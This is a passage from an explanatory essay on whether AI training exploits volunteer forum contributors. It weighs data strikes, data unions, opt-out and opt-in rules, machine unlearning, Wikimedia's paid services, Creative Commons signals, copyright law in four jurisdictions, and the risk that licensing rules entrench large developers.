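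Contributors can also give their data to a company's rival. In another simulation, published in 2021, Vincent and Hecht found that if 20% of a company's users shared their data with a small competitor, they could in some cases bring it 80% of the way to the company's best performance. The tactic suits data such as film ratings, which the first company can keep to itself. It would not help Ana, because every AI company can already copy her answers.

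A strike against a large language model would need far more people. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its training data grows. The formula implies that removing a random half of a training set of ten trillion word fragments would raise the error by about 1% at most. Small changes in this measure can matter more than they sound, but no organiser could realistically recruit half of everyone who writes online.

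However, strikers don't have to be a random sample. If the 200 people who understand a specialised database tool stopped explaining its new versions, a model might have no other explanation to learn from. This would hurt an AI company less if its coding agent could work out the answers by running the tool. Lymphoma patients have more leverage because their posts are harder to replace, but their strike would mostly hurt other patients. A strike on Ana's forum would likewise hurt the beginner with a broken database long before it hurt any AI company.

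Moderators are in a stronger position because their work has to be done every day. Stack Overflow's moderators won concessions in 2023 by refusing to do it. But they were striking against the company that ran the site, so their success is weak evidence that volunteers could influence an AI company they have no dealings with.

A data union, which would bargain for many contributors at once, is the most direct answer to the exploitation claim because it addresses the difference between what one person's answers are worth to a company and what all the contributors' answers are worth together. Wührl and colleagues designed their framework for crediting data to support this kind of collective bargaining. They also point out that creators and readers are often the same people, who would like to be paid for their own work and to use everyone else's for free. Members of a data union would have to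 agree on which they wanted more.

The union would also need something to withhold. Ana's published answers are under a licence that already lets companies use them, so the union could bargain only over new answers, and contributors who didn't join could undercut it. In the United States, independent contributors who jointly set a price may also break competition law, because the exemption that allows workers to bargain together covers employees. For this reason, American collecting societies for music have worked under court supervision since the 1940s.

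Vincent warns that data one group shares openly may weaken another group's bargaining power, and may help companies with the most computers more than it helps charities. If Ana's free explanations are nearly as useful as a professional author's programming manual, the company has less reason to license the manual. Vincent calls this a bitter pill, but he still wants communities to be free to publish openly, and others to have ways of sharing data with restrictions.

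### Opting out and opting in

An opt-out rule lets companies train on a work unless its owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires the owner's permission first. The choice matters mainly because most people never respond. Only 44 people had opted out by the time BigCode trained its StarCoder model, so nearly everyone's code stayed in. If the same people had stayed silent under an opt-in rule, BigCode would have had almost no code.

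*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy paper that Meta paid for, defends opt-out as a compromise because developers don't need a licence for every item and owners keep some control. Biga argues that no rule can be best for both sides, since easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He adds that copyright still protects creators against what a model produces. That protection has some value for a novelist, but it wouldn't help Ana when a chatbot explains her discovery in new words.

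Opt-out also works badly in practice. Ana can't edit her forum's robots.txt file, so the owner makes the choice for her. Other people may have copied her answers to sites she has never heard of. According to Hutiri and colleagues, bots obey stricter instructions less often, and one large public dataset of pictures and captions contained hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices. They also note that an individual can't realistically opt out of every AI system, or keep up as new ones appear.

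An objection is much less useful once a company has trained the model. The reliable way to remove Ana's answers is to train again without them, which can cost many millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore tried to make trained models unlearn particular material, usually through further training that makes the unwanted text less probable. Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods in 2024. When the methods were also designed to preserve the model's other abilities, an average of about 21% of the targeted knowledge remained. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models, which is a common way to make them cheaper to run.

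Ana might notice no difference even if a company removed her answers from a model perfectly. If Ben posted the same fix, the model would still have learned it from him. The company may also have used that model to write training text for the next one, and then nobody can trace what came from Ana. Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model, and in 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission made the weight-loss company WW delete algorithms built with children's data that it had collected unlawfully. It's hard to imagine a court ordering the deletion of a model with hundreds of millions of users because of one programmer's answers.

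Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI division, would move the decision to the point when someone uses the model. Creators' work would be excluded by default, and they could set conditions for its use, such as allowing it in classrooms but not in advertising. Software would check each request against the conditions of the creators whose work it draws on. The researchers demonstrate the idea with music, where a user might ask for a song in a named singer's style. But a programmer who asks why a database is losing data doesn't name anyone, so the software would have no obvious way to link the request to Ana's conditions.

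Under an effective opt-in rule, a forum would lose much of its archive, because many old posts come from people who have died or forgotten their passwords. The rule would suit the support group better than the programming forum, because the patients wrote for one another and the group can ask its current members.

### Paying for upkeep

Wikipedia's text is free for anyone to copy, but the Wikimedia Foundation charges companies for services that deliver it. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) describes these services as immediate access to the latest version of an article, hourly updated downloads of whole language editions, and a live feed of changes. It names Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Perplexity and several smaller firms as partners.

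Wikimedia Enterprise earned $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, more than double the previous year's total, according to its financial report. It had 13 commercial customers and supplied 4% of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue. It later announced that it had become profitable. Its income is still small next to Reddit's $140 million of non-advertising revenue in 2025. Wikimedia can only offer customers convenience and cannot threaten to cut them off as Reddit can.

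This comes close to satisfying the fair-share claim. Heavy users help pay for the servers they burden, donors don't have to subsidise them, and readers lose nothing. But it doesn't pay editors or replace the visitors who might have become editors. It also depends on a non-profit owner. If Ana's forum belonged to an ordinary company, the same service might just add to its profits.

Creative Commons, the organisation behind Ana's licence, has been working on a more general tool called CC signals. The first version, in 2025, let the keeper of a collection state what it wanted from AI developers, such as credit, a contribution of money or help, or open release of the resulting model. Companies could ignore these requests. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) announced that credit is now required and that the organisation is developing conditions on access to whole collections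 that a keeper could legally enforce. Companies that download in bulk would face more conditions, and public-interest users none. Creative Commons planned to test its proposals within the year.

The plan could help a forum more than it helps Ana, because whoever keeps the collection sets the terms. Conditions on access wouldn't bind a company that already has a copy. They would work best for material that changes often, because an old copy soon loses its value.

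In the small surveys, programmers asked for credit more often than any other remedy except respect for their licences. Creative Commons argues that language models can't give credit because of how developers chose to design them, and it doesn't accept this as an excuse. It accepts that existing models can't easily be changed, and is concentrating on systems that look up specific pages before they answer. A chatbot that finds Ana's post this way can name her and link to it, but one that learned the fix in training usually can't identify the source.

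Wührl and colleagues observe that users may not open a linked source if they feel the chatbot has answered their question. They also distinguish money from recognition. A flat fee can pay people without tracing their work, but people can't build a reputation unless readers know which answers are theirs. Ana is a volunteer who writes partly for her standing on the forum, so a visible name could matter more to her than any payment the market is likely to produce.

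A company could also repay contributors in kind by publishing its model for anyone to run and adapt. This would honour the spirit of a share-alike licence, and it would let Ana's forum build its own assistant. Vincent argues in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* that AI still works somewhat like a public good, because so many people benefit from it, but that the situation is precarious. Open release would spread the benefits more widely, but a free model can draw readers away from the original sites just as well as a paid one. A developer also can't withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

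### The law in four places

**European Union.** A 2019 directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. For web pages, the owner must reserve it in a form that software can read. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data.

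It was unclear whether the mining exception covers training generative AI. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, argued that training involves copying but that the exception can cover it without unreasonably harming rights holders. His *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concerns a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He considered the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The court doesn't have to follow any part of his opinion.

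Lawmakers may still change the rules. The European Parliament voted in March 2026 to urge new protection for creative works (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026), but only the European Commission can propose a law. In *Copyright & AI*, an article for a technology industry project, Wham (2026) warns the Commission against imposing opt-out methods that don't work and would make AI development more expensive. Wham prefers international standards, and Biga also wants standard, machine-readable reservations. Neither proposal would give Ana a say unless the standard let individual members attach their wishes to their own posts.

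**United Kingdom.** British law has allowed data mining without permission since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. In 2024 the government proposed extending this exception to commercial training, while letting rights holders opt out. Ministers backed away from the proposal after most respondents to the consultation demanded licences. Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025, which did not change copyright law but required the government to report on the options.

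In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a statutory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Authors could not refuse, but developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to rights holders. The plan is closer to a levy than anything proposed in the other three places. Forum contributors would benefit only if the body found a way to pay people who belong to no collecting society.

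**United States.** The country has left the question mostly to its courts, where plaintiffs filed eight new AI copyright suits in November 2026 alone (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*). In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for using their personal data or copyrighted work without express consent. The bill covers unregistered works, so it would remove one of Ana's main obstacles, but she would still have to show that the company had used her answers.

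### Who would gain from the new rules

Rules that make companies pay for data can protect the largest ones from competition. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026. A licence at the price Google paid Reddit, $60 million a year, would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of that revenue. A university or a start-up couldn't afford one such licence. This objection applies strongly to learnrights and private deals, but much less to a levy, which takes the same percentage from everyone and could exempt small developers.

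Macpherson and Tumadóttir see this happening already. They use the term "extractive enclosure" for AI companies' practice of taking free material from the web and then securing the best sources through exclusive contracts. Publishers respond with "defensive enclosure" by putting up paywalls, blocking crawlers and going to court. Together, these could produce a bargain that suits large developers and large rights holders but excludes everyone else. Macpherson and Tumadóttir therefore propose principles for judging reforms by their effect on shared knowledge, and not only by whether they satisfy those two groups.

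Charging crawlers for each visit is one proposed remedy, but it can reduce open access. Cloudflare began testing such a system in 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, the site replies with a price, and the crawler either pays or leaves. Creative Commons has "significant reservations" about these systems and fears that they "could become new concentrations of power", according to The Verge's *The Creative Commons says pay-to-crawl shouldn't be a website's default setting*. Libraries that archive the web and researchers who study misinformation also use crawlers, and a charge meant for OpenAI may stop them before it stops OpenAI. Creative Commons is nevertheless working with the RSL Collective, a group that develops machine-readable licence terms, on a way for creators to collect contributions from AI companies.

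The most serious problem for unpaid contributors is that platforms tend to keep the money. Site owners set the price for crawlers, sign the licences and edit robots.txt. A rule that only improved their bargaining position would give Reddit more to sell without giving its users or moderators any more of the proceeds. Lawmakers could attach conditions, for example by requiring a platform that licenses its members' posts to spend part of the fee on moderation or to hold a vote before it signs. A vote would be worth having even if the fee were tiny, since Stack Overflow's users were angry in 2024 about an agreement made without consulting them.
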